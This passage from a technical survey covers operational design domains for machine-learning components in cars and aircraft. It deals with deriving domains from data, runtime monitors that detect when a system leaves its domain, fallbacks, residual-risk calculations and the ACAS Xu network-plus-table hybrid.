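| Novelty | inside on the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | takeoff in unusually warm air, with temperature unlisted |

A point's category depends on whether it is judged against the model's ODD or the constituent's. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent. The outlier in the table is a feasible corner case for the constituent, which has to accept it.

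Novelty data are the most troublesome. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number. A model whose only inputs are Mach number and altitude can receive an ordinary-looking input and give a response that is wrong for the actual conditions. Monitoring the listed parameters cannot reveal this, because both are within their limits. Kaakai and colleagues observe that if engineers could detect such data in operation, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter.

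An ODD can also be too small. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and will discover in service that the limit should have been Mach 0.5.

### Why separate ranges are not enough

The infeasible corner case shows that separate ranges for Mach number and altitude do not define the takeoff region. Mach 0 and 15,000 feet are each permitted, but not together. Other combinations may be physically possible but untested. Suppose a landing system's testers flew in crosswinds of up to 30 knots on clear days, and in visibility down to 500 m on calm days. An ODD that states only those two limits also permits a 30-knot crosswind in 500 m visibility, which nobody tested.

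The problem can grow quickly with the number of parameters. If the tested conditions fill a circle, they cover 79% of the smallest square around it. If they fill a ball in higher dimensions, they cover only 16% of the smallest box around it in five dimensions and 0.25% in ten.

Developers can exclude an untested corner with a conditional entry, like the lower speed limit in rain, if they know the parameters depend on each other. They could also replace the box with the convex hull of the tested conditions. The hull excludes some corners but includes every combination that lies between tested ones, whether or not anyone has tested it. In the landing example, it would include a 15-knot crosswind in moderate visibility, which is also untested.

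Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive a more closely fitting region from records of operating conditions. Each record is a point with one coordinate per parameter. Developers set some records aside for calibration and merge near-duplicates among the rest, so that a condition doesn't gain influence just because a recorder stored it many times. Each remaining record *x_i* becomes an anchor with an affinity function,

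α_i(*x*) = exp(−½ (*x* − *x_i*)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (*x* − *x_i*)).

This is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σ_i controls how fast it falls along each parameter. The method calculates Σ_i from the distance to the nearest other anchor, giving wide functions to anchors in well-covered areas and narrow ones to isolated anchors. The affinities of all *N* anchors then combine into

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)),

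and a condition belongs to the ODD if α(*x*) is at least a threshold ζ.

For example, suppose one parameter has anchors at 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. At *x* = 0.5, halfway between them, each anchor contributes 0.61 and the combined affinity is 0.85. The point *x* = 1.5 is just as far from its nearest anchor, but its combined affinity is 0.61 because it has data on only one side. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the gap between the anchors and reject *x* = 1.5.

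The method sets the threshold ζ from the calibration records, using the same kind of rank argument as conformal prediction. If developers accept a 10% chance of wrongly excluding a condition, a new condition from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the domain. Developers can also supply conditions they know should be outside. If any of these has too high an affinity, the method repeatedly narrows the function that contributes most to that affinity until it is low enough.

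Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two preliminary parts of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One part advises on vertical manoeuvres and the other on horizontal ones. Other researchers had already defined an ODD for each, so Christensen's team could compare the derived region with the known one at a million points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the points in the known vertical ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal one. The 10% applies to conditions distributed like those in the recorded flights, which did not cover large parts of either ODD.

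The researchers also cut out the region of the vertical data where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining data wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when it was given the region's recorded points as known exclusions.

The method is less reliable when data are sparse in many dimensions. On an artificial five-dimensional ODD with 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5, it wrongly accepted 86% of outside points. With calibrated thresholds, it excluded at least 93% of outside points in tests on three artificial ODDs, including the five-dimensional one. However, the guarantee covers only wrongful exclusion, not the more dangerous error of accepting a condition outside the ODD.

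The derived region also shows only where there are data. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, it includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that don't. Developers could bring it closer to the conforming region by using only conditions in which the component passed its tests and treating those in which it failed as known exclusions. They would then need fresh data to check the result. Like the lists of proved polytopes, the vertical region, which was built from 622,110 anchors, is easy for a computer to evaluate but too large to print in a manual.

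### Linking the description to requirements and data

An ODD also helps developers organise requirements. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive requirements for a camera system that keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway. They start by requiring the car to stay within a safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive a limit on the perception system, whose estimate of the car's sideways position must not be off by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames. Among the resulting requirements on the network are that it must find more than 91% of lane markings and that more than 99.5% of its detections must be real.

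These requirements apply to partial operational domains, which are subsets of the ODD for particular operating situations. The first might cover driving in sunshine and the second the same driving in rain. Developers add more until the union covers everything in the ODD that affects the network. They leave out attributes that don't affect the network, which may include air temperature, but record each omission so that an assessor can compare the union with the full ODD. These omissions save a lot of work, since ten attributes with three values each would give 59,049 combinations.

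Merging the partial domains can cause the box problem again, by allowing combinations that none of them included. Suppose one domain covers straight roads in sunshine and another covers bends in rain. A merged description that lists "straight or bend" and "sunshine or rain" also allows bends in sunshine and straight roads in rain. Changing one attribute at a time avoids this for the first two domains, but not necessarily for later ones.

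One step in the chain of requirements is also weak. According to Shahbeigi and colleagues' model of how errors build up over successive frames, accuracy must be at least 97.3%, but they set the requirement at 88.9%. They justify the lower figure by citing other safeguards in the system and validation results, but they don't give the calculation. Because each step is written down, an assessor can at least find this gap.

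Developers can trace data in a similar way. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes describing an ODD as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's possible motion, the other traffic and the environment. Logical rules remove meaningless combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway. Developers then link every scenario to the data points that represent it and check whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the proportions represent the ODD without bias.

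Tracing from the ODD to the data reveals scenarios with too few images. In the sample ODD for the daytime car, developers might find thousands of images of rural roads and thousands more of rainy streets, but only a dozen of rural roads in rain. Tracing from the data to the ODD reveals images that belong to no scenario. The runway researchers did this when they discarded images taken outside their ODD. Rabe expects the process to shrink datasets while preserving performance, but experiments on public driving datasets are still to come.

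### Combining the domains of several components

A system that needs several components at once can work only where all of them work. If their domains are *D*₁ to *D_n*, the system's domain can be no larger than the intersection,

*D*₁ ∩ *D*₂ ∩ … ∩ *D_n*.

If a car needs a pedestrian detector that works only by day, a lane detector that works only on marked roads and a satellite receiver that works only with a clear view of the sky, it can drive itself only by day, on marked roads, under open sky. The system's domain is limited to the conditions its components share, so it can shrink quickly as components are added. If each of five components covers 90% of driving time, the system covers at most 90%. It covers about 59% if the times they exclude are independent, and 50% if those times never overlap.

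Engineers can calculate the intersection only if the descriptions use the same attributes and the same rule for missing attributes. If the lane detector's ODD has no entry for the height of the sun, a permissive reading leaves the pedestrian detector's limit unchanged, while a restrictive reading could leave the car with no domain.

A component can fail its requirements within the intersection of the components' operating domains, even if that intersection is correct. Suppose a pedestrian detector must miss no more than 1% of pedestrians. It misses 0.2% in cities and 1.8% on rural roads, so with equal numbers of pedestrians in each, it misses exactly 1% overall and passes. If another component restricts the car to rural roads, the detector's miss rate rises to 1.8% and it fails. Developers therefore have to recalculate error rates for the intersection.

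One component can also cause the next to operate outside its domain. In Shahbeigi and colleagues' car, the perception system may fill gaps in the lane markings from earlier detections for at most 0.94 seconds. If the lane detector loses the markings for two seconds, the gap exceeds this limit even though the road and weather are within every component's ODD. Kaakai and colleagues note that a constituent can contain several models with separate ODDs, but they leave the interactions between them to future work.

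### Whether a human description fits a network

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that relying too heavily on descriptions of the operating domain will cause engineers to miss safety problems. Operating limits suit conventional systems because engineers can design the components for the stated conditions. The operator understands those conditions much as the designers do, and can act when the system leaves them. A learned component has no such understanding. Their examples include street art on a building that a common object detector labelled as a bus, and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They argue that tightening the ODD or adding tests and training data closes a few more gaps at best and may create false confidence.

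A temperature sensor has no concept of temperature either, but its operating limits work because temperature largely determines when it fails. The objection is strongest where the listed attributes do not determine when the network fails. Developers list fog because it is difficult for people, but Ryan and McDermid warn that it may not be equally difficult for a network. Hardly anyone would think to list murals, even though they could make a network fail.

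No list of attributes can be complete, as PAS 1883 acknowledges. ASAM instead measures completeness against a chosen taxonomy. An ODD is complete if it places every attribute in the taxonomy inside or outside the domain. Engineers can check this, and in restrictive mode anything they forget is excluded by default. But a restrictive ODD with no entry for murals would formally exclude every street that has one, and the car would still drive there because it cannot recognise murals.

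Kaakai and colleagues rely on searching thoroughly for parameters during development, then analysing data collected in service. If the search misses a parameter, the service data can reveal it only after the system has encountered the problem.

Testing can partly solve this problem without relying on the list. If developers draw their test images at random from real operation within the ODD, murals appear about as often as they will in service, and any errors they cause count towards the measured failure rate. A claim about the average failure rate can therefore be valid even though nobody listed murals. However, the average can hide failures on particular streets, and it may not hold in a city with more murals.

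Ryan and McDermid propose examining the network to find the domain in which it actually works, comparing this with the human description, and designing safeguards for the gaps. The proofs and slice searches described earlier do some of this, but the proofs cover small sets of images, and many slice searches start from attributes that people chose. Ryan and McDermid would retrain the network only if a gap is serious and no other safeguard is more effective, since retraining can shift the actual domain and require a revised safety analysis. They are unsure how feasible the approach is. It would require translating the network's internal model into real-world conditions that a safety engineer can use.

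## Detecting a domain exit and responding to it

A car with a daylight-only pedestrian detector must recognise nightfall and respond safely. Engineers call the function that detects such a change a runtime monitor. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describe such monitoring as mandatory under aviation certification guidance.

Some monitors compare the operating conditions with the ODD, some compare each input with the training data, and some estimate the uncertainty of the network's output.

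### Checking the listed conditions

The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with the limits in the ODD. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests of such a monitor on a six-rotor drone. The drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land on anybody, so a neural network searched its camera images for people. The network's ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera tilts of up to 10°, inside marked areas of an airfield at Cochstedt.

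Even altitude takes some work to check, because a satellite receiver gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, not above the ground. The monitor therefore subtracts the terrain height stored in a map. If that height is 10 m too high, a drone at 55 m can appear to be at 45 m. For position, the monitor uses four overlapping zones and a "tube" around the planned route. It distinguishes "inside", "close to crossing" and "outside", so it can give a warning before the drone exits.

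Engineers can generate some checks from a model of the ODD instead of writing every one by hand. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes converting such a model into a specification for RTLola, a framework that monitors streams of data. The researchers tried this on recorded log files and aim to use it in flight later.

The Cochstedt team flew twelve flights in October 2022, using mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 images. Six flights were deliberately too fast, too high, too low or too tilted for the ODD. The researchers labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. Over all flights, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were real) was 0.74 and its recall (the share of the mannequins it found) was 0.51. On the images inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

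So the limits do separate good conditions from bad ones. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and even a perfect ODD monitor would have accepted all of those images. The size of the improvement also depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the ODD. These scores describe only the detector, and measuring how often the monitor itself missed an exit would require an independent record of the true altitude, speed and angle. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the tests do not show how the aircraft would have behaved after an alarm.

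Direct checks miss any condition that no sensor measures or that nobody listed, such as the unusually warm air in Kaakai and colleagues' takeoff example. They also fail when a sensor gives a wrong but plausible reading. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, adds a cross-check for cars with a detailed map that compares the lane markings and landmarks the car perceives with those on the map. A large disagreement suggests something is wrong, though an outdated map could cause it as easily as a failing camera.

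### Checking the image and the network's activations

On the twelfth Cochstedt flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so every listed condition was inside the ODD.

A second monitor calculates the four image properties that Dario and colleagues also used. Brightness and saturation are averages over all pixels. Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 grey levels, and stands in for contrast. The edge value is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply. Brightness, saturation and entropy were about the same with and without the tape, but the edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Any threshold between these two values would have separated the blurred images from the rest.

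The result is clear, but it covers only one fault on one airfield. Torens and colleagues conclude only that detecting blur this way might be feasible. A sharp picture of fresh snow might also have few edges and so be mistaken for a blurred one.

Developers have to decide how to combine the properties. If they reject an image whenever any of the four is unusual, and each check rejects 1% of ordinary images, the checks together reject between 1% and 4% of them. Torens and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the properties vary together:

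*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

where *x* holds the four values for the new image, *μ* their averages over the training images and *S* their covariances. Suppose brightness and edges usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness and 1.5 below in edges has an ordinary value for each. Its distance, calculated from these two properties, is 6.7, while an image 1.5 above average in both has a distance of only 1.5. As with a confidence threshold, a stricter cutoff leaves the aircraft without a detector more often.

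Whole-image statistics can't reveal much about small objects. A person who occupies 20 by 20 pixels fills 0.03% of the drone's 1,280 by 960 image, so unusual clothing or an unusual posture would hardly change any of the four values.

Developers can compare the network's internal activations, the outputs of its neurons, with those recorded on the training images. Activations determine the network's answer more directly than brightness does, and an image with ordinary brightness can still produce unusual activations. The landing-system research on out-of-model-scope images, mentioned earlier, uses this method. But the check fails if a straight road produces the activations typical of a runway.

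### Uncertainty estimates

The third kind of monitor uses an estimate of the network's own uncertainty. Many classifiers output a confidence score, which selective prediction compares with a threshold. Monte Carlo dropout, another common method, runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. If the answers vary widely, the estimated uncertainty is high. Ensembles compare the answers of several separately trained networks.

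*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) separates uncertainty caused by noisy data from uncertainty caused by a lack of training data. A grainy picture of a familiar road sign mainly produces the first kind, and a sharp picture of a foreign sign produces the second. Most methods that directly output a score target noise, while dropout and ensembles approximate the effect of missing data. A monitor that estimates only the first kind can therefore report high confidence in a new country.

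Sicking and colleagues argue that methods of estimating uncertainty have different strengths and weaknesses, including how well they generalise to new inputs, so developers should give the uncertainty estimator its own requirements and tests. In one of their examples, a system should not outline the structures in a CT scan unless it is 99.5% certain. In their procedure, developers collect and quantify such requirements, choose a method, test its estimates and search for systematic weaknesses. They want the tests to concentrate on dangerous situations and on the transition to data unlike the training data.

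A good average score can hide weaknesses here too. Suppose a network assigns 99% confidence to each of 10,000 answers and gets 100 of them wrong. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But if 80 of the wrong answers come from 400 foggy images, the error rate in fog is 20%, and the monitor still accepts all 400.

A monitor is also reliable only within a certain domain. This applies to simple sensors as much as to uncertainty estimates, since a satellite receiver loses its position in a tunnel and a rain sensor stays dry under a bridge. The monitor's domain may end in the same place as the detector's, which would make the monitor unreliable just beyond that point, where it matters most.

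Testers need to measure a monitor's miss rate separately for each kind of exit. If rain causes 90% of exits and fog causes the other 10%, a monitor that misses 1% of the rain exits and 41% of the fog exits has an overall miss rate of 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for fog alone is below 5%, testers need 59 independent exits into fog without a miss.

### Joining causes, conditions and uncertainty in automated parking

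*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines several of these signals for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver leaves it at a drop-off point. A neural network detects obstacles, and the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

One method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and works backwards to the events that could cause it and the conditions behind those events, such as fog, low light or speed. These conditions become attributes of the operational design domain (ODD). The fault tree that links them to the hazard also gives the structure of a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of events depend on each other. The network also represents how well the training data cover relevant situations, how much the detector's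 outputs vary under Monte Carlo dropout, and how adequate the tests were. While the car is driving, the program enters the observed conditions into the network and calculates the probability that the detector is behaving correctly, with a variance to show how uncertain that probability is.

A probability can account for uncertainty about whether it is raining, while a fixed limit has to treat the night as either rainy or dry. Suppose the model gives the detector a 90% chance of working correctly on a dry night and 70% on a rainy one, and the rain sensor indicates an 80% chance of rain. The detector's overall chance of working correctly is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%.

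The result depends on the model's probabilities, which experts initially supply. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance suggest refining them with data from operation or simulation. They also use simulation to redraw the limits of the ODD, with a learning algorithm that turns simulated successes and failures into rules. The published rules show why someone should check them. In certain light and visibility, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h in light rain, so a car doing 60 km/h in those conditions is both outside and inside the ODD. Ending the exclusion at 56.64 km/h would remove the contradiction. In heavier rain, the rules accept the car when visibility is below about 2.6 km and reject it when visibility is better, which makes no obvious sense.

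The work is a proof of concept. Before a car could rely on the calculated probability, developers would have to show that the detector fails more often when the probability is low.

### Shrinking the domain after a fault

A car can also leave its domain when one of its own parts fails, even if the weather and the road stay the same. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's 2018 thesis at the University of Waterloo, proposed that the car store a representation of its ODD and modify it as its capabilities change. Colwell and colleagues called the result a restricted operational domain. If *h* describes which parts are working, the car may operate in a domain *D*(*h*) that is always a subset of the full ODD.

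If the radar fails on a car that may normally drive at up to 50 km/h, a restricted domain could let the car continue to a garage at up to 30 km/h in dry daylight. Without a restricted domain, the designers would have to make the car end its journey when the fault occurs.

Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe how the parts of Colwell's design work together:

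1. Health monitors check the car's components for faults.
2. A manager uses their results to work out the current restrictions.
3. Another monitor checks whether the car is inside the restricted domain.
4. A supervisor chooses how to respond, for example with an emergency manoeuvre.

When the radar fails at 50 km/h, the limit drops to 30 km/h and the car is immediately outside its domain. Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car needs 2.8 seconds and 31 m to slow to the new limit. Nolte and colleagues note that decisions at this level can take seconds, and that a car must compensate for critical errors much faster. They want the car to adapt its driving to its remaining capabilities and think it could also need a separate fallback layer that reacts immediately.

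Colwell implemented the approach on the university's research vehicle, which shows that engineers can build it. Proving that each restricted domain is safe takes more work. Ten parts that can each work or fail give 1,024 combinations, and designers need separate evidence for each combination they want to use. The health monitors also have to detect the fault. A camera with tape over its lens still delivers pictures on time and would pass an electrical self-test. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal by other researchers for occasional "self-characterization" manoeuvres to find out what a car can still do. A short brake test would be one example.

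The domain can also be narrowed when nothing in the car is broken. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the related idea of a μ-ODD, a small domain for a particular driving situation. On an icy road, for instance, the car would drive more slowly and carefully.

### The risk that remains

Monitors make mistakes, and so do fallbacks. We can estimate how much risk they leave by considering each demand, meaning each occasion on which the system needs a correct answer. Let *p* be the share of demands that occur outside the domain, *m* the monitor's miss rate (the share of those demands that it wrongly accepts) and *a* its false-alarm rate (the share of demands inside the domain that it wrongly rejects). The detector fails with probability *e*_in inside the domain and *e*_out outside it, and the fallback fails with probability *e*_fallback.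 The probability of failure per demand is

(1 − *p*)[(1 − *a*)*e*_in + *a* *e*_fallback] + *p*[*m* *e*_out + (1 − *m*)*e*_fallback].

The table uses invented values: *p* = 0.02, *m* = 0.05, *a* = 0.01, *e*_in = 0.00001, *e*_out = 0.01 and *e*_fallback = 0.0001.

| Case | Calculation | Failures per million demands | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, detector used | 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.00001 | 9.7 | 43% |
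| Inside, false alarm | 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Outside, exit missed | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 10.0 | 44% |
| Outside, exit detected | 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.0001 | 1.9 | 8% |
| Total | | 22.6 | 100% |

The total failure rate is 22.6 per million demands, more than twice the detector's rate inside its domain. Missed exits make up one demand in a thousand but cause about 44% of the failures. Without a monitor there would be about 210 failures per million demands, so the monitor removes most of the risk despite the exits it misses.

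Making the monitor stricter might not help. Suppose a new threshold cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1% but raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. The system would then use its fallback for 12% of demands instead of 3%. This extra use cancels the gain from fewer misses, so the total is still 22.6 per million.

The value of *e*_out is the hardest to justify. The developers claim nothing about the detector outside its domain, so a cautious assessor might assume that it always fails there. With *e*_out = 1, missed exits alone would cause 1,000 failures per million demands. To bring that back to 10, the monitor could miss only one exit in 2,000, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 independent exits without a miss.

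The calculation also assumes that the detector is no more likely to fail on the exits the monitor misses than on the others. If the two tend to fail together, the risk can be much higher. Suppose the detector still fails on 1% of demands outside the domain overall, but on 10% of those the monitor misses. Missed exits then cause 100 failures per million instead of 10, and the total rises to about 113. In the worst case, all the detector's failures outside the domain occur on missed exits, and the total is about 213 per million, slightly worse than with no monitor.

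Correlation can also lower the total. A monitor might catch all dense fog and miss only thin mist, in which the detector works nearly as well as in clear air. If the detector failed on 0.1% of the missed exits, the total would fall to 13.6 per million.

Shared causes make the harmful kind of correlation likely. An uncertainty estimate comes from the same network as the answer it is meant to check, and a monitor that reads the same camera as the network is affected by the same dirt on the lens. In the Cochstedt tests, the detector and both monitors ran on one computer. Torens and colleagues deliberately left independent hardware out of the experiment, though they note that it is important for certification. A separate sensor removes only some shared causes, since heavy rain can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

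The fallback can also share the detector's weakness. If the fog outside the domain raises the fallback's failure probability to 1%, the same as the detector's, the total risk is about 211 per million. The monitor then does not reduce the risk, even though it detects 95% of the exits.

### Fallbacks and the time they need

Once the monitor detects an exit, the system can switch to another controller, hand over to a person or make a controlled stop.

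Switching to another controller is the fastest response if that controller is already running. The next section describes a collision-avoidance system that switches from a neural network to a table. To avoid reacting to a single glitch, a monitor can wait for three bad images in a row. The Cochstedt network processed up to 15 images a second, so this wait would add about 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 m.

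A system near the limit of its domain can switch between the network and its replacement many times a minute. Designers can prevent this by using two thresholds, for example by rejecting the network above 50 m and accepting it again only below 45 m. They also have to decide whether to re-enable the network at all after an exit. Torens and colleagues point out that if one exit permanently disables an essential function, the system will often be unavailable unless exits are rare or the replacement is nearly as capable.

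Handing over to a person takes longer because the person has to notice the alarm, understand the situation and take the controls. Somebody who has been reading may need many seconds. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels 278 m during a 10-second handover. Torens and colleagues' design keeps the pilot continuously informed with a constant view of the camera image, a warning light that comes on when the monitor rejects images, and a counter that shows how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. They also suggest several warning levels before the exit. A remote driver also needs a working radio link. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* ties the conditions for remote driving to the vehicle's ability to bring itself to safety, and proposes a dedicated system for doing so.

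If people given too little warning of a handover fail in 0.5% of cases (*e*_fallback = 0.005), the total calculated earlier rises from 22.6 to 164 failures per million demands. False alarms cause 49 of these, because each one puts an unprepared person in charge of a car that was working properly.

Road engineers call a controlled stop a minimal risk manoeuvre and the resulting state a minimal risk condition. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes the manoeuvre as the alternative to a human safety driver, often consisting of controlled deceleration. Braking from 100 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 9.3 seconds and 129 m. If the car first waits 10 seconds for a driver who never responds, it travels about 406 m in all without a person in control.

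After a fault, safety depends on where the car stops as well as how quickly. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites simulation and design studies to argue that engineers should not treat a faulty system as simply "working" or "not working". It also reports one finding that the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affect safety. A car that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that drives on for another minute with a weakened detector.

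Most aircraft cannot stop in flight. The air taxi described by Torens and colleagues could hover and check again, request help from a pilot or fly to another landing site. Each option runs out eventually; hovering, for example, drains the battery. False detections at many landing sites at once could also fill the alternative sites, and somebody could cause those detections on purpose.

An artificial pancreas could suspend insulin when a monitor rejects the network's prediction. This protects a patient whose glucose is falling, but glucose rises over the following hours without insulin, so suspension is only a temporary fallback. The monitor must also reject the prediction before the pump delivers the dose.

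When no response can make the system safe immediately, it has to start responding before it reaches the limit. If a condition changes at a rate *r* per second and the response takes *T* seconds, the warning has to come while the condition is still at least *r* × *T* from the limit. Suppose a detector needs visibility of at least 200 m and the driver needs 10 seconds to respond. If visibility is falling by 100 m a minute, a warning at 217 m is early enough. But if the car drives into a fog bank and visibility falls from 500 m to 200 m in five seconds, even a warning at the first change is too late. The car then needs a fallback that already works in fog, or it has to slow down beforehand whenever fog banks are likely.

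Some exits, such as sunset or a tunnel marked on a map, are easier to foresee, so the car can plan before it sets off where to hand over control.

The Cochstedt drone leaves its network's ODD on every landing, because the ODD ends 20 m above the ground. The network therefore has to finish its search for people before the drone descends below 20 m. At 1 m/s, the rest of the descent takes 20 seconds, which is long enough for somebody to walk onto the landing pad, so another sensor or a pilot watching the video has to cover it.

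## A collision avoidance network with a table for the regions it gets wrong

Engineers trained the neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to imitate a large table of advice. The aircraft can therefore fall back on the table wherever a network gets the advice wrong. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a hybrid system that does this. For a simplified version of the problem, they proved in which regions the networks' advice agrees with the table and kept the table for the other regions.

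### Five advisories and four gigabytes

Once a second, ACAS Xu takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

The advice comes from lookup tables the developers computed in advance. For every listed situation, a table holds a cost for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest cost. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports how many values the tables list for each input.

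| Input | Values listed |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 41 |
| Direction of the intruder | 39 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | 39 |
| Aircraft's own speed | 12 |
| Intruder's speed | 12 |
| Time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation | 10 |

Multiplying these numbers gives just under 90 million situations. The best advice also depends on the previous advisory, so there are five tables. Each table stores five two-byte costs per situation, so together they take about 4.5 GB, close to the 4 GB that Damour and colleagues report. Few memory devices that large meet the constraints of aircraft electronics. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest versions of one GE flight management computer have 512 MB.

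Neural networks are much smaller than the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that networks needing less than 3 MB could replace it, and Pagetti (2023), one of the hybrid's designers, gives the same figure. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which makes 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks take 2.4 MB, which is consistent with the reported figure. Damour and colleagues put the same networks at 150 MB, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

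### Where the networks go wrong

When the aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, about 95% of the table's advice is "clear of conflict". Within 5,000 feet only 15% is, and most of the rest is a strong left or right turn. Damour and colleagues found that networks copied the table less accurately as the distance shrank. At very short range the advisories' scores are nearly equal, so a small error in one can change which is lowest.

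Boniol and colleagues compared five of the earlier 45 networks with the table. The networks matched the table at 92% to 99% of the points marked clear of conflict, but at only 57% to 70% of the points where the table advises a turn. If 95% of the points are clear of conflict, a network that matches the table at 98% of those and 58% of the others still matches it at 96% of all points.

Simulation alone cannot rule out such errors. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which also accept every value between the table's points. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks' advice together with the aircraft's resulting movements and concluded that the early prototype's networks were unsafe.

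### Checking the network box by box

Damour and colleagues trained new networks on the whole table and evaluated them on the same data, without the usual separate test set, because they wanted the networks to memorise the table. They selected two designs, one with six layers of 50 neurons and one whose layers shrink from 128 neurons to 16.

They then looked for the places where each network departs from the table:

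1. They divided the input space into boxes, using the table's own values as the edges.
2. For each box, they collected the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. They checked whether every advisory the network could give anywhere in the box was among those.
4. They put each box that failed on a list, to be covered by the original table.

For a box *b*, the requirement in the third step is

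decisions_network(*b*) ⊆ decisions_table(*b*).

A box that spans a range of distances, directions and headings has eight corners. If the table lists "clear of conflict" at all eight, the network must give that advisory throughout the box. If the table lists "strong left" at five corners and "clear of conflict" at the other three, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box, but it must never advise a right turn.

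A fast tool called DeepPoly first checked each box by over-approximating the set of advisories that the network can give in it. If the table allows every advisory in this set, the box passes. Otherwise the result is undecided, and an exact solver, either Reluplex or Planet, checks the box. For the simplified problem of 304,000 boxes, DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes, depending on the network, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the system orders a turn.

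In flight, a check module determines which box the aircraft is in. The system uses the table if that box is on the list and the network otherwise. The module only has to compare a few numbers with the edges of the boxes. A faulty distance reading could still make it select the wrong box, but the same reading would also lead to a wrong lookup in the original table.

The network conforms to the requirement only in the boxes that passed. The hybrid conforms in all 304,000, because the table covers the others.

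### How many boxes failed

Damour and colleagues report how much memory the failed boxes need, at 24 bytes per box. Christensen and colleagues quote much larger sizes from the same work. The table divides both sets of figures by 24 to give the number of boxes.

| Networks | Size in Damour et al. | Failed boxes | Size in Christensen et al. | Failed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier networks | 974 kB | 40,600 (13%) | not quoted | |
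| New, equal layers | 4.1 kB | 171 (0.06%) | 162 kB | 6,750 (2.2%) |
| New, shrinking layers | 4.0 kB | 167 (0.05%) | 39 kB | 1,625 (0.5%) |

The two accounts differ by a factor of about 40 for one network and 10 for the other. On either account, the new networks fail in at most a sixth as many boxes as the earlier ones, and the list fits easily in an aircraft's memory. The 24 bytes hold only the positions of two opposite corners. Storing five two-byte costs for all eight corners would add just 80 bytes per box.

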